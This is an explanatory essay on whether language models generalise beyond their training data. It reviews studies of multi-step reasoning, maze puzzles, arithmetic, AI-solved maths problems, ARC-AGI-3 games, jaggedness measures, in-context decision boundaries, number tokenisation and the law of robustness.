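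| Training data | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps, written out | 92% | 63% | 36% | 22% |
| Three-step chains, written out | 99% | 96% | 89% | 79% |
| Three- and five-step chains, written out | 100% | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| Three-step chains, answer only | 76% | 30% | 11% | 5% |

There are nearly two million possible sequences of nine operations, and the model trained on three-step chains had seen about 1,660 examples, none longer than three steps, so it can't have stored the answers. Even when one of the operations appeared only in single-step examples, accuracy on nine steps was between 67% and 87%, depending on the operation. Removing the list of remaining operations and the current input from each written step lowered average accuracy on seven steps from 85% to 68%.

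These results look like the opposite of Zhao and colleagues', but differences in the training data could explain this. Two operations make only four pairs, which a model can learn one by one, whereas five operations make 125 sequences of three, so it's much easier to learn the five operations separately. Qwen3 also had the benefit of pretraining.

Accuracy still fell with length. If the error rate per step had stayed the same as in the three-step tests, nine-step accuracy would have been about 98% instead of 79%. In the first six steps of a nine-step chain, the list of remaining operations is longer than any in the three-step training data, so even the individual steps are somewhat unfamiliar.

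### Larger maps and more turns

In the puzzles of Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026), in *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, a player has to cross a square grid to a treasure without falling into a hole. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, a model with 7 billion parameters that reads text and images, on 1,000 maps ranging from 3×3 to 6×6. They then tested it on maps from 7×7 to 10×10 with the treasure farther away than in any training map. All the models in this table received the maps as lists of coordinates:

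| What the model writes before answering | Familiar sizes | Larger maps, distant treasure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% | 7% |
| A description of each move in words | 91% | 9% |
| The coordinates after each move | 93% | 75% |
| Both | 95% | 83% |
| The steps of the A* search algorithm | 98% | 74% |

The five models differ by 11 percentage points on familiar map sizes and by 76 on larger maps. So the distance from the training data at which this model stops working depends on what it writes down as it goes, as Liang, Yuan and Zhou also found. Showing the model all the shortest routes through the same 1,000 maps, instead of one route per map, raised its score from 83% to 91%.

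A* always finds a route if one exists, so a model that had learned it would do as well on winding routes as on straight ones. On maps of the familiar sizes, however, this model's accuracy was 46% when the shortest route needed at least five turns, and 10% when it needed eight. Such routes were rare in the training data. The model could therefore handle a larger map but not a more winding route on a small one, and measuring distance from the training data by map size would have missed the problem. A further 1,000 maps with routes in all four directions raised its accuracy on larger maps of that kind from 17% to 55%.

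The study also gives a reason to be careful with tests that rely on fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can make a model worse at generalising. Before fine-tuning, a Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters solved 78% of the larger maps with a distant treasure. After training on coordinates and descriptions, it solved only 50%, although it did as well as before on small maps.

### Arithmetic with a gap in the data

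Two binary numbers can be close in value but differ in many digits, so researchers can use arithmetic to compare distance in value with distance in digits. Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, trained a transformer with 701,000 parameters to add and multiply numbers from 0 to 127. Blending the answers to similar-looking questions would not work, because changing one binary digit of a question can change every digit of the answer. For example, 1 + 126 is 01111111 in binary, while 1 + 127 is 10000000.

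Maltoni and Ferrara trained a language model on three quarters of the 16,384 possible problems in an addition task, and it answered nearly all the rest correctly. It had not done this by memorising, because when they replaced the correct answers with random ones, the model got only 88% of its training set right after 1,000 passes, whereas it had learned to add in fewer than 50.

They then removed a whole region of 4,096 questions from the training data and tested the model on it. In one version, the region contained the questions whose digits were most similar to those of one chosen question. In the other, it contained all the questions in which both numbers were between 32 and 95:

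| Questions kept out of training | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 100% | 98.9% |
| Similar digits | 100% | 97.5% |
| Similar values | 93.7% | 94.3% |

A gap in the training data hardly mattered when it was in the digits, but it did when it was in the values. Maltoni and Ferrara infer that the model converts the digits into an internal representation of the two values, fits a smooth function in that representation and converts the result back into digits. Consistent with this inference, the distances between the network's states halfway through the decoder correlated more strongly with differences in value (0.89) than with differences in digits (0.61) for addition.

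If that is right, the model does interpolate, but between quantities instead of strings of symbols. Because the researchers fixed both measures of distance before looking at the results, this is a better test of interpolation than finding a suitable space afterwards. However, the numbers from 32 to 95 are exactly the ones that begin with 01 or 10 when written with seven binary digits. The second gap therefore also removed those two combinations of leading digits, and a model that worked on two neighbouring digits at a time might have struggled there too. Under either explanation, a model that had perfectly learned the rule for carrying would not have lost 6 points.

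Even the harder test stayed fairly close to the training data. The gap was in the middle of the range, with training examples on all sides, and no question used a number above 127.

### Is it all recombination?

Jeremy Howard, who teaches the fast.ai course on machine learning, argued in an interview released in March 2026 that language models cannot work usefully outside their training distribution. He compares them to a curve fitted to points on a graph, which veers off wildly beyond the last point. He thinks models seem creative because their training data contain so much human work that can be combined in so many ways.

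Howard's main example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Anthropic's Claude wrote it in the language Rust, and Anthropic presented it as independent work because Claude had no access to the source code of other compilers while writing it. Howard points out that Claude's training data included many existing compilers and a lot of Rust code, and he calls the result an interpolation between the two. As evidence, he says that it shares an unusual design choice with LLVM, a widely used compiler system, and that LLVM's creator considers the choice a mistake. He also reports that, in his own research, models go from clever to foolish as soon as he tries something new.

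The shared mistake is good evidence that Claude drew on LLVM, but much weaker evidence about what Claude could have done without it. Howard's experience with his own projects is also hard to interpret, because he uses the model's failures to identify the edge of the training distribution. If a wrong answer is taken to show that the question was outside the distribution, and a right answer that it was inside, no result could count against the theory.

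Critics of this view reply that any realistic new task is familiar in some respects and unfamiliar in others, so it is rarely clear whether a model failed to interpolate or to extrapolate. They add that nobody has tested the assumption that models extrapolate worse than people. People also do badly on tasks unlike any they have practised, and several groups often make the same discovery at about the same time, once its last prerequisite is available. A fair comparison would need tasks equally unfamiliar to both, and what a person has learned from is even harder to list than a model's training data.

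### Open problems in mathematics

In March, Howard extended his argument to mathematics. Based on what mathematicians had told him, he said that models were solving only those problems where combining closely related human results was enough. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the company had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and that the results covered 90 of the 500 most prominent open problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

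In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

These results rule out retrieval as a general explanation, although retrieval does happen in mathematics. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website where Thomas Bloom collects problems posed by Paul Erdős. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved", but some had been solved years earlier and someone had only rediscovered or checked the solution. A model can look up a solution in an old paper only if someone has already solved the problem.

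The training data might still have contained unpublished solutions. In *Slopocalypse*, the mathematician Peter Woit asks whether OpenAI's model got its proofs from mathematicians' private work. That could explain individual cases, but it could explain all 372 only if mathematicians had kept hundreds of solutions to themselves.

Recombination is much harder to rule out. Every proof consists of definitions, known theorems and accepted steps of reasoning, so one can describe any proof, including a human one, as a new arrangement of old parts. It's therefore true that models use existing parts, but this doesn't tell us what their limits are. Finding the right parts is also different from blending nearby training examples. Someone who knows 10,000 theorems and needs five of them has about $8 \times 10^{17}$ sets to choose from, before deciding how to apply any of them.

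Howard goes further, saying that the parts are closely related and that combining them takes no insight. Several results are evidence against this. In May 2026, OpenAI disproved a conjecture from 1946 about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that human researchers adapted the central technique a week later to disprove another major conjecture. If the method had been an obvious combination of familiar work, specialists would probably have used it before.

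Some of the October results also contradicted what experts believed. One was a way to multiply integers in slightly fewer steps than most experts had thought possible. A model that blended the opinions in its training text would have repeated the consensus, but a model could still have overturned it by combining known methods.

djbinder found that counterexamples, which can be a matter of searching through many cases, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* mentions two AI counterexamples from July 2026 alone, one against a conjecture that had stood for 153 years.

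The failures would be the best evidence on Howard's stronger claim. OpenAI's model apparently made no progress on roughly 3,600 of the problems it tried, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that the company has not released data on which ones. If the solved problems were close to existing methods and the unsolved ones far from them, by a measure chosen in advance, that would support Howard. The results show that models can reach well beyond known answers, but without this comparison they don't show how a problem's distance from existing methods affects the chance of solving it.

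### Games without instructions

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests models on small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. When the benchmark was new, every leading model scored below 1%, according to R&D World, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score at 0.50%. In July 2026, *Current Limitations of LLMs* (2026) still listed such puzzles among the biggest gaps between models and people, because GPT-5.6 scored below 10%.

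That description lasted about two months. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, lists these scores as of 20 November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |

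Inkling 2 Small solves most of the static visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the earlier benchmark, but almost none of the games. The strongest models' success on the games therefore doesn't extend to every model that does well on the puzzles.

Memory makes a large difference too. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when it also kept its hidden reasoning between requests. When it kept that reasoning and ran on its highest effort setting, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It recorded the rules of each game in its notes, using a compact shorthand of its own.

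The notes suggest that a model can cope with a game that was not in its training data by collecting data on the game as it plays and working from that, a form of in-context learning. A general way of exploring, testing rules and planning still has to carry over from training. Zhao and colleagues' models could not collect data in this way, since each received one puzzle with undefined labels and had to answer at once.

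Even if the games are new to the models, they may not be a new kind of task. ARC Prize publishes some of them, and developers have good reason to train on similar ones. ARC Prize also points out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world. Still, language models had surpassed the July scores by September, so those scores were not a limit on what the models can do.

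### Uneven skill is not a decision boundary

People often call this pattern of strengths and weaknesses jagged, or speak of a jagged frontier. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind, give the word a definition. For each task $i$, they measure how many standard deviations the model's score $x_i$ lies above or below the human average:

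$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

They cap extreme values, for example at 3 in either direction, and define the jaggedness index $J$ as the standard deviation of the $z_i$ across tasks. In their worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.99 above the average of human experts in a mathematics competition and 1.02 below the human average on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. With two tasks, $J$ is half the gap between the two scores, or 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scores higher on both tasks, at 2.29 and 0.47, and the gap is smaller, so $J$ falls to 0.91.

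A model that was better or worse than people by the same amount on every task would have $J = 0$, whatever its overall ability. The index depends on the choice of tasks and on the human baseline, and two tasks are far too few to describe a model.

Jaggedness in this sense is unrelated to the shape of a decision boundary. Each $z_i$ is an average over many questions, and the tasks have no natural order, so rearranging the bars can make the chart's outline look smoother or rougher. A decision boundary separates individual inputs in a space where some inputs are closer together than others. A model with $J = 0$ could still change its answer whenever someone replaced a word with a synonym, and a model that was very good at algebra and very bad at mazes could give stable answers to both.

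## What do the boundaries between a model's answers look like?

Plotting a decision boundary as a picture requires a task with only two inputs, and most prompts have far more. In *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) therefore asked models to label pairs of numbers. Their plots show ragged boundaries, with islands of one label inside regions of the other, and are the main source for the claim that language models have irregular decision boundaries. But the models they tested are now old, and some of the raggedness may come from how models process numbers.

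### Foo and Bar on a grid

The prompt is a list of examples, each a pair of numbers with the label "Foo" or "Bar". In the paper's example prompt, the pairs (64, 24) and (34, 41) are labeled Bar, and (96, 49) is labeled Foo. The list ends with a new pair, which the model has to label. This is in-context learning, so the weights stay fixed and the model has only the examples to learn from.

Each pair is a point in the plane. The team laid a grid of 50 by 50 points over the area that the examples covered, asked about each point in a separate prompt, and coloured it by the answer. For the open models, they took the label with the higher score, so those pictures contain no random speckle. For OpenAI's models, they used whichever token the model generated.

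The examples came from three standard classification tasks. The linear task has two clusters separated by a straight line, the circle task has a small ring inside a larger one, and the moon task has two interlocking half-circles. The seven models were a pruned Llama 2 with 1.3 billion parameters, Llama 2 with 7 billion and with 13 billion, Llama 3 with 8 billion, Mistral with 7 billion, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

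Every model in the main comparison gave a fragmented boundary, even on the linear task with 128 examples. Standard classifiers gave much cleaner boundaries, including a decision tree, a small neural network, a vote among the five nearest examples, and a support vector machine (SVM), which maximizes the gap between the classes.

The models were still often accurate. On 100 new test points, Llama 3 and Mistral improved with more examples about as fast as an SVM and a neural network. A model can be accurate despite ragged boundaries because the test points come from the same clusters as the examples, while the grid also covers areas with few or no examples. If 30% of the grid is fragmented but only 2% of test points fall there, random guessing in that area lowers accuracy by just one percentage point.

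Zhao, Nguyen and Grover judged smoothness by eye rather than measuring it, and they drew each boundary at only one magnification, which isn't enough to distinguish a fractal boundary from a merely fragmented one. If each coordinate is a whole number from 0 to 99, as in the printed prompt, there are only 10,000 possible points and no finer detail between them.

### Size, order, labels and precision

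The team found no clear link between a model's size and the smoothness of its boundary. GPT-4o, the most capable model they tried, also had fragmented regions. Larger models did tend to be more accurate, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model was often the least accurate.

This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the models also differ in training data, design and tokens. Only the three Llama 2 models come close to forming a series, and one of them is a cut-down version. A strong smoothing effect would probably have been visible, but a modest one, which some theories of large networks suggest, could easily have gone unnoticed.

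The boundary of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 also stayed fragmented as the team increased the number of examples from 8 to 256, even though accuracy tended to rise.

The team gave Llama 3 the same 32 examples in five different orders and got five different boundaries. An SVM would give the same boundary each time, but a transformer might not, because when it processes each example, it can draw only on that one and those before it.

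The names of the labels also mattered. Exchanging "Foo" and "Bar" between the two classes flipped predictions. A learner with no prior associations for the words would have kept the same regions and exchanged their names. The team concludes that the models still use what they know about the words.

Finally, the team reduced the numerical precision of Llama 2's parameters from 8 bits to 4. Some regions around examples of one class switched to the other, mostly where the model had given each label a probability of about 50%.

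All these effects could have the same cause, a difference in scores that changes too slowly across the plane. Write the difference as

$$g(x) = z_{\text{Foo}}(x) - z_{\text{Bar}}(x)$$

so that the boundary is where $g = 0$. Suppose $g$ rises by 0.02 per grid step, with an irregular ripple of up to 0.1 in either direction because the model handles some numbers oddly. The ripple can then produce the wrong answer up to five steps from where the boundary should be, a band that covers a fifth of the grid. A slight preference for one label, worth 0.2, would move the whole boundary by ten steps. If $g$ rose by 1 per step instead, neither would matter much. The precision result fits this explanation, but the team did not measure the slope of $g$, so it remains a guess.

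### What made the boundary smoother

The team then tried several ways of smoothing the boundary:

| Change | Smoother? |
|---|---|
| More examples in the prompt, picked at random | No |
| Fine-tuning on the prompt's own 128 examples | No |
| Fine-tuning the output layer on 1,000 other tasks | No |
| Fine-tuning the token embeddings on those tasks | Yes |
| Fine-tuning the attention layers on those tasks | Yes |
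| More examples, picked where the model was least certain | Yes |

The test tasks differed from the 1,000 training tasks in that their clusters were closer together and the inner ring was nearer in size to the outer one. Llama 3 also improved on circles, moons and tasks with three or four classes after training only on two-class linear tasks. It can't have learned those shapes from straight lines, so it must have learned something more general, perhaps how to treat a pair of numbers as a point.

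For the last row of the table, the team found the grid points where the two labels were closest to equally likely, chose some that were far apart, and added them to the prompt with correct labels. These examples gave a smoother boundary and higher accuracy than the same number of random ones. The remaining uncertain points lay along the boundary, as one would expect if $g$ had become steeper, instead of being scattered over the plane.

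The team trained small transformers from scratch for this kind of task, with 100,000 to 9.7 million parameters. These learned smooth boundaries for the moons, so ragged boundaries are not inherent to transformers. The smaller of these networks generalised better than the larger ones.

### Newer models

GPT-4o and Llama 3 date from 2024, and models have changed a lot since then. The closest thing to a replication is in Garnelo and Czarnecki's *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026). They gave Claude Opus 4.6 sixty labelled points from each of twenty two-dimensional tasks, including moons, circles, spirals and checkerboards, and asked it to label a 20-by-20 grid of points without tools.

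They compared the answers with those of 252 versions of standard classifiers. A Gaussian process, which gives nearby points similar answers, matched Claude best, agreeing on 91.6% of grid points. Copying the label of the nearest example agreed on 91.0%. The 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 also matched distance-based methods best. So in two dimensions, these models behave much as the loose sense of interpolation suggests.

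The boundary of a nearest-example classifier can be ragged, and one mislabelled example is enough to create an island. But it can't be fractal, because it is made of straight edges midway between neighbouring examples, and sixty examples have at most $3 \times 60 - 6 = 174$ such edges. Claude's boundary might still be more complicated, because Claude's answers differed from the Gaussian process's on about 34 of the 400 points per task. Most of these points were near boundaries or in ambiguous areas.

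This doesn't show that newer models have smoother boundaries. Garnelo and Czarnecki repeated each task ten times and took the majority answer, which removes much of the scatter. They also asked about 100 points in each prompt, so the model could make each answer consistent with its earlier ones, whereas the 2024 study used a separate prompt for each point. Settling the question would require running the 2024 procedure on a current model.

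In a separate test with 160 examples, Garnelo and Czarnecki asked Claude for a formula describing the rule it had used. Both the formula and the predictions matched the true pattern in 6 of the 20 tasks. In 4 others the predictions largely matched but the formula didn't, and in the remaining 10 neither did. Asking a model to describe its boundary is therefore less reliable than plotting the boundary from its predictions.

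Two-dimensional pictures may also be a poor guide to tasks with more inputs. When the researchers rewrote their two-dimensional tasks as tables of up to 64 columns, each a mixture of the original two, Claude's accuracy fell rapidly, while the standard classifiers did as well as before or better. On ordinary datasets with many columns, none of the 252 classifiers agreed with Claude on more than 64.8% of predictions, and nobody yet knows what kind of boundary Claude draws there.

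### Numbers as strings of tokens

A classifier such as an SVM receives the number 10 as a quantity, but a language model receives it as one or more tokens, and the tokens for nearby numbers can differ a lot.

Gemma and Qwen use one token per digit. Ignoring spaces, the point (9, 50) becomes 9, 5, 0, and its neighbour (10, 50) becomes 1, 0, 5, 0. The first token is different, and the digits of 50 are one place later in the second sequence. The point (19, 50) is nine times as far from (10, 50) as (9, 50) is, but its tokens, 1, 9, 5, 0, match those of (10, 50) in three of four places.

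Llama 3 has a single token for each of these numbers. In its vocabulary, 9 is entry 24 and 10 is entry 605, so the model has to learn from its training text that 10 comes after 9. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), a survey of such problems, also attributes a well-known error to tokenisation, in which models say that 9.11 is larger than 9.9.

Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, measured how far apart models place neighbouring numbers internally. He put numbers into sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed", recorded the vectors in each layer, and calculated the distance between every pair of numbers. He then compared two formulas for those distances. One depends only on the ratio of the numbers:

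$$d_{ij} = |\log x_i - \log x_j|$$

The second formula adds 1 to this distance whenever the two numbers have different digit counts. With natural logarithms, the distance from 9 to 10 is 0.105 under the first formula and 1.105 under the second.

The second formula fitted better in every middle layer he tested in all six models, which had 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters. The extra term raised the average correlation with the measured distances by 0.023 to 0.087 around 10, depending on the model, and by 0.162 to 0.476 around 100. A false boundary at 15 made the fit worse, and one at 150 improved it by at most 0.042. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.42 to 2.29 times as long as the average step elsewhere.

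A change in the number of tokens can't be the whole cause, because Llama 3 showed the effect at 10 without such a change. Cacioli suggests that extra tokens amplify the effect, but Llama 3 doesn't fit that well either. According to Ni, Llama 3 groups digits in threes, so 99 and 100 should both be single tokens, yet its gain of 0.319 at 100 was larger than those of Mistral, Gemma and Qwen. Something else about longer numbers must matter, such as the kinds of sentences people use them in.

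This distortion probably explains little of the fragmentation in the 2024 pictures. The coordinates in the printed prompt run from 21 to 96, so they all have two digits. Even if the grid crossed 10, the change in digit count would create a straight boundary there rather than islands all over the plane. Changes in the leading digit, such as from 39 to 40, could create a boundary every ten units, but Cacioli's controls at 15 and 150 don't test for that.

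### Does the grid test classification or number reading?

A ragged boundary on the grid could mean that a model is bad at classification, or that it misjudges where the points are. In one of the 2024 experiments, Zhao, Nguyen and Grover froze the main part of a Llama model and trained new layers around it. The boundary was smoother when they added a new input layer that took the numbers as quantities than when they added only a new output layer and left the numbers as text. This suggests that the boundary is ragged partly because the model reads numbers poorly.

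Giving the model numbers as text can't make this roughness unavoidable, though, because fine-tuning the attention layers also smoothed the boundary while the numbers remained text. Four of Cacioli's models also chose the larger of two numbers correctly at least 99.9% of the time. But a model that can compare two numbers may still be unable to combine 128 pairs accurately.

The team tried to show that the boundaries are also irregular for real language. They turned each text in six classification datasets, covering subjects such as film reviews, hate speech and financial news, into a vector. They then compressed the vectors to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar items close together, and gave Llama 3 the resulting coordinates. The boundaries were again irregular.

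This check doesn't answer the objection, because Llama 3 received only pairs of numbers, not the texts. It also adds a complication that the team acknowledges, which is that t-SNE distorts distances. An irregular map could give any classifier a ragged boundary.

A simpler test would be to add 7 to every coordinate in the prompt, for both the examples and the query. This wouldn't change the geometry, so a model that processed the numbers correctly should produce the same picture, shifted by 7. If the islands moved relative to the examples, they would depend on the digits.

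Garnelo and Czarnecki tested a related idea by rounding the numbers in their larger tables to one, four or eight decimal places. Accuracy didn't change, so the number of digits was not the main obstacle there. But the rounded numbers were still text, and the experiment measured accuracy, not the shape of a boundary.

A word can also be split into tokens in more than one way. In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) asked open models to replace marked words in news articles. Sometimes a model wrote the same word with different tokens, for instance "unbelievable" as "un", "bel" and "ievable" instead of as one token. They interpret this as the model treating the two versions as different words, although random sampling could also produce some of these cases. Larger models did not reliably avoid the problem. So even when the distance between two texts is zero, the model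 may receive different inputs.

### Boundaries between whole answers

"Foo" and "Bar" are very short answers. For longer ones, there are far too many possible sequences to compare. The method that Liang and colleagues propose, the Decision Potential Surface, gives each prompt $x$ a height:

$$\Phi(x) = \big(\log P(y_1 \mid x) - \log P(y_2 \mid x)\big)^2$$

Here $y_1$ is the most probable answer and $y_2$ the runner-up. The height is zero when they tie, so the decision boundary is the set of prompts at height zero. The height is 0.16 if the two answers have probabilities of 30% and 20%, and about 46 if they have 90% and 0.1%. An exact tie is unlikely for any prompt somebody could type, so the low areas are more useful than the zeros. At a height of 0.01, the leading answer is only about 11% more likely than the runner-up.

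For one-token answers, the model calculates every token's probability at once, so the height is easy to find. In the grid experiment, it would be $g(x)^2$, provided that the two labels were the most likely tokens. For longer answers, Liang and colleagues sample $K$ answers from the model, calculate the probability of each, and use the two most probable distinct answers. If the sample includes the model's most probable answer but misses the second most probable, the estimated height is too large, and a prompt near a boundary can appear to be far from it.

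The paper's main theorem limits the error of the estimate $\Phi_K$:

$$|\Phi_K(x) - \Phi(x)| \le 2R^2\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2K}}$$

$R$ is the difference in log-probability between the most and least likely answers in the sample, and the true gap between the two most likely answers must not exceed $R$. By the theorem, the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ minus a small term for the chance that the sample misses the most likely answer.

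That can't be right in general. Suppose the leading answer has probability 0.5, the runner-up has probability 0.0001, and 500 billion other answers share the rest, at $10^{-12}$ each. A sample of 1,000 answers misses the runner-up about 90% of the time. The estimated height is then 726 instead of 73, an error of 653. Under the formula with $\delta = 0.05$, the error should exceed 68 at most about 5% of the time.

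Another theorem in the paper avoids this problem by including the probability of finding the runner-up. Let $\Delta$ be the true gap in log-probability between the top two answers, and let $p_2$ be the total probability of all answers, other than the leader, that are no more than $\eta$ below the runner-up in log-probability. Then the error is at most $\eta(2\Delta + \eta)$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

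$$K \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{P(y_1 \mid x)} \quad\text{and}\quad K \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{p_2}$$

In the example, an exact result ($\eta = 0$) with 95% confidence requires about 37,000 samples. Long answers need many more. If the most probable answer has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, its total probability is about 0.00003, and 2,500 samples have only a 6% chance of containing it. Liang and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest studying one token at a time in such cases.

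They tested the method mainly on a Llama 3.2 model with a billion parameters, increasing $K$ from 10 to 20,000. The estimates settled quickly. With 10,000 samples, the error was below 64 with 90% confidence and below 256 with 99% confidence. But an error of 64 is large for finding boundaries, because it could make one of two equally likely top answers appear about 3,000 times as likely as the other. The errors are also measured against the estimate from 20,000 samples, so they don't reflect answers missing from that sample.

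Liang and colleagues state that changing the temperature leaves the boundary in place. That is true for single tokens but not necessarily for whole answers, because models normally apply the temperature at each token. In the earlier example of greedy decoding, the best text starting with A had a probability of 0.30 and the best one starting with B had 0.36. Suppose that the remaining probability after A is split equally among ten other tokens, while after B it all goes to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.63 and 0.30, so the text starting with A becomes the most probable.

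Liang and colleagues also use the surface to compare models before and after further training. On a set of harmful requests, models trained to refuse had a lower and flatter surface than the originals. They interpret this as the removal of confident harmful answers. But a low height means a near-tie, so these prompts are close to a boundary. The height doesn't show which answers are tied. They could be two wordings of the same refusal, or a refusal and a harmful answer.

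In the other comparison, the team made Llama 2 forget the Harry Potter books. When they trained it only to get worse at predicting the books, the surface became jagged even for unrelated prompts. Training it on other text at the same time prevented much of the damage.

To draw these surfaces, the team reduced the prompts to two dimensions and filled in the heights between them. They correctly point out that this doesn't affect the height at each prompt. But it does affect how jagged the surface looks, because that depends on which prompts end up next to each other. Measuring how much the height changes when one word of a prompt changes would avoid this problem.

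## Do larger models have smoother boundaries?

The grid experiment showed no clear link between a model's size and the smoothness of its boundary, but there is a theoretical reason to expect one. In 2021, Bubeck and Sellke proved that a model with too few parameters cannot fit noisy data smoothly, no matter how it is trained. They call the result a universal law of robustness.

### The law of robustness

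Suppose that a model with $p$ parameters learns from $n$ examples, each with $d$ input numbers and a noisy target value. Someone who knew the true pattern but not the noise would still have an average squared error of $\sigma^2$, the noise level. If the model's training error is below $\sigma^2$ by a margin $\varepsilon$, it must have fitted some of the noise. The law then sets a minimum for its Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit change in input. In the notation of Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, it is

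$$\text{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where the symbol $\gtrsim$ leaves out a constant and some logarithms.

With a million examples of 1,000 input numbers each, $nd$ is a billion. The square root is then 10 for a model with ten million parameters and 1 for a model with a billion. Fitting the data takes roughly one parameter per example, but fitting it with a Lipschitz constant near 1 takes about 1,000, or $d$ times as many.

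The main assumption is isoperimetry, which means that any function with Lipschitz constant $L$ stays within about $L/\sqrt{d}$ of its average on nearly all inputs. Normally distributed inputs scaled to a typical length of 1 have this property, and so do inputs spread evenly over a sphere. The law also assumes independent examples, a single output, and a model whose function changes gradually as its parameters change.

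The proof is easiest to follow when the targets $z_i$ are pure noise with an average of zero. If the average of $(z_i - f(x_i))^2$ is at most $\sigma^2 - \varepsilon$, then expanding the square gives, approximately,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i f(x_i) \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

So the model's outputs have to correlate with the noise. A single function $f$ chosen in advance could do this only by chance. Its constant part contributes little because the noise averages out, and the rest varies by only about $L/\sqrt{d}$. The correlation therefore varies by about $L/\sqrt{nd}$, and the chance that it reaches $\varepsilon/2$ is around $e^{-\varepsilon^2 nd/L^2}$, ignoring constants.

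This coincidence has many chances to occur, because training can select from all the functions the model's parameters allow. About $e^p$ functions are enough to approximate all of them, again ignoring logarithms. The coincidence is likely to occur for at least one of them only if $e^p \cdot e^{-\varepsilon^2 nd/L^2}$ isn't tiny, which requires $L \ge \varepsilon\sqrt{nd/p}$.

The 10 in the example is not a realistic Lipschitz constant. Peter works out explicit constants but doesn't try to optimize them. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the minimum his formula guarantees for the model with ten million parameters is less than 0.005. The law is useful for showing how the minimum changes with size, and here it is about ten times higher for the smaller model. The factor of $d$ depends on isoperimetry. For arbitrary data in a bounded region, Peter cites a weaker law with $\sqrt{n/p}$, which is only 0.3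 for ten million parameters.

### A lower bound is not a smooth model

The law rules out smooth fits by small models, but it doesn't imply that large models fit smoothly. A network with a billion parameters can represent very jagged functions as well as smooth ones, and which it learns depends on its design and training. Peter describes work by Bombari and colleagues on two simple kinds of network. One, in which only the last layer is trained, stayed fragile at every size by their measure of sensitivity, while the other became robust once it had about $nd$ parameters.

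A small Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee a smooth decision boundary either. Dividing all of a model's scores by 100 reduces its Lipschitz constant by a factor of 100 but leaves the boundary exactly where it was. The constant does limit how close the boundary comes to the examples. If the model outputs 1 for one class and −1 for the other, with the boundary at 0, then a Lipschitz constant of 10 allows the boundary within 0.1 of an example, while a constant of 1 keeps it at least 1 away. In a version for classifiers by von Berg and colleagues, the average distance to the boundary is at most about $p/(n\sqrt{d})$. Peter notes that this version trades off the same three quantities at a different rate. Neither version determines how many corners the boundary has.

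The law probably gives no minimum for a large pretrained language model, because the bound is proportional to $\varepsilon$, which is positive only if training error is below the noise level. Such a model lacks the capacity to fit its corpus, so its loss is almost certainly above the inherent unpredictability of the text. The law is more relevant to fine-tuning, where a model may train on a small dataset until it fits nearly all of it.

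One of Peter's extensions allows many outputs, and another allows each input to depend on the one before, as in a Markov chain. Both seem to bring the law closer to language, but the second doesn't cover a model that learns from running text. It requires the noise in each target to be independent of the other targets once all the inputs are known. In next-token prediction, each target becomes part of the next input, so knowing all the inputs means knowing the target.

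### Image classifiers near the fitting threshold

In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) examined decision boundaries directly. They took three CIFAR-10 images at a time and coloured each point on the plane through them in pixel space by the class the network predicted there. Their fragmentation score is the number of separate regions in such a picture, averaged over 1,000 sets of three images. They then repeated Nakkiran and colleagues' double descent experiment with ResNet-18 networks, from width 1 to the standard 64.

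When 20% of the training labels were wrong, the score peaked sharply at a width of about 10, close to the threshold at which the network can just fit its data. Test error in double descent also peaks around this threshold. Much of the fragmentation had gone by width 20, and the boundaries were smooth at width 64. With correct labels, the score peaked only slightly, near width 7, and the pictures hardly changed beyond width 4.

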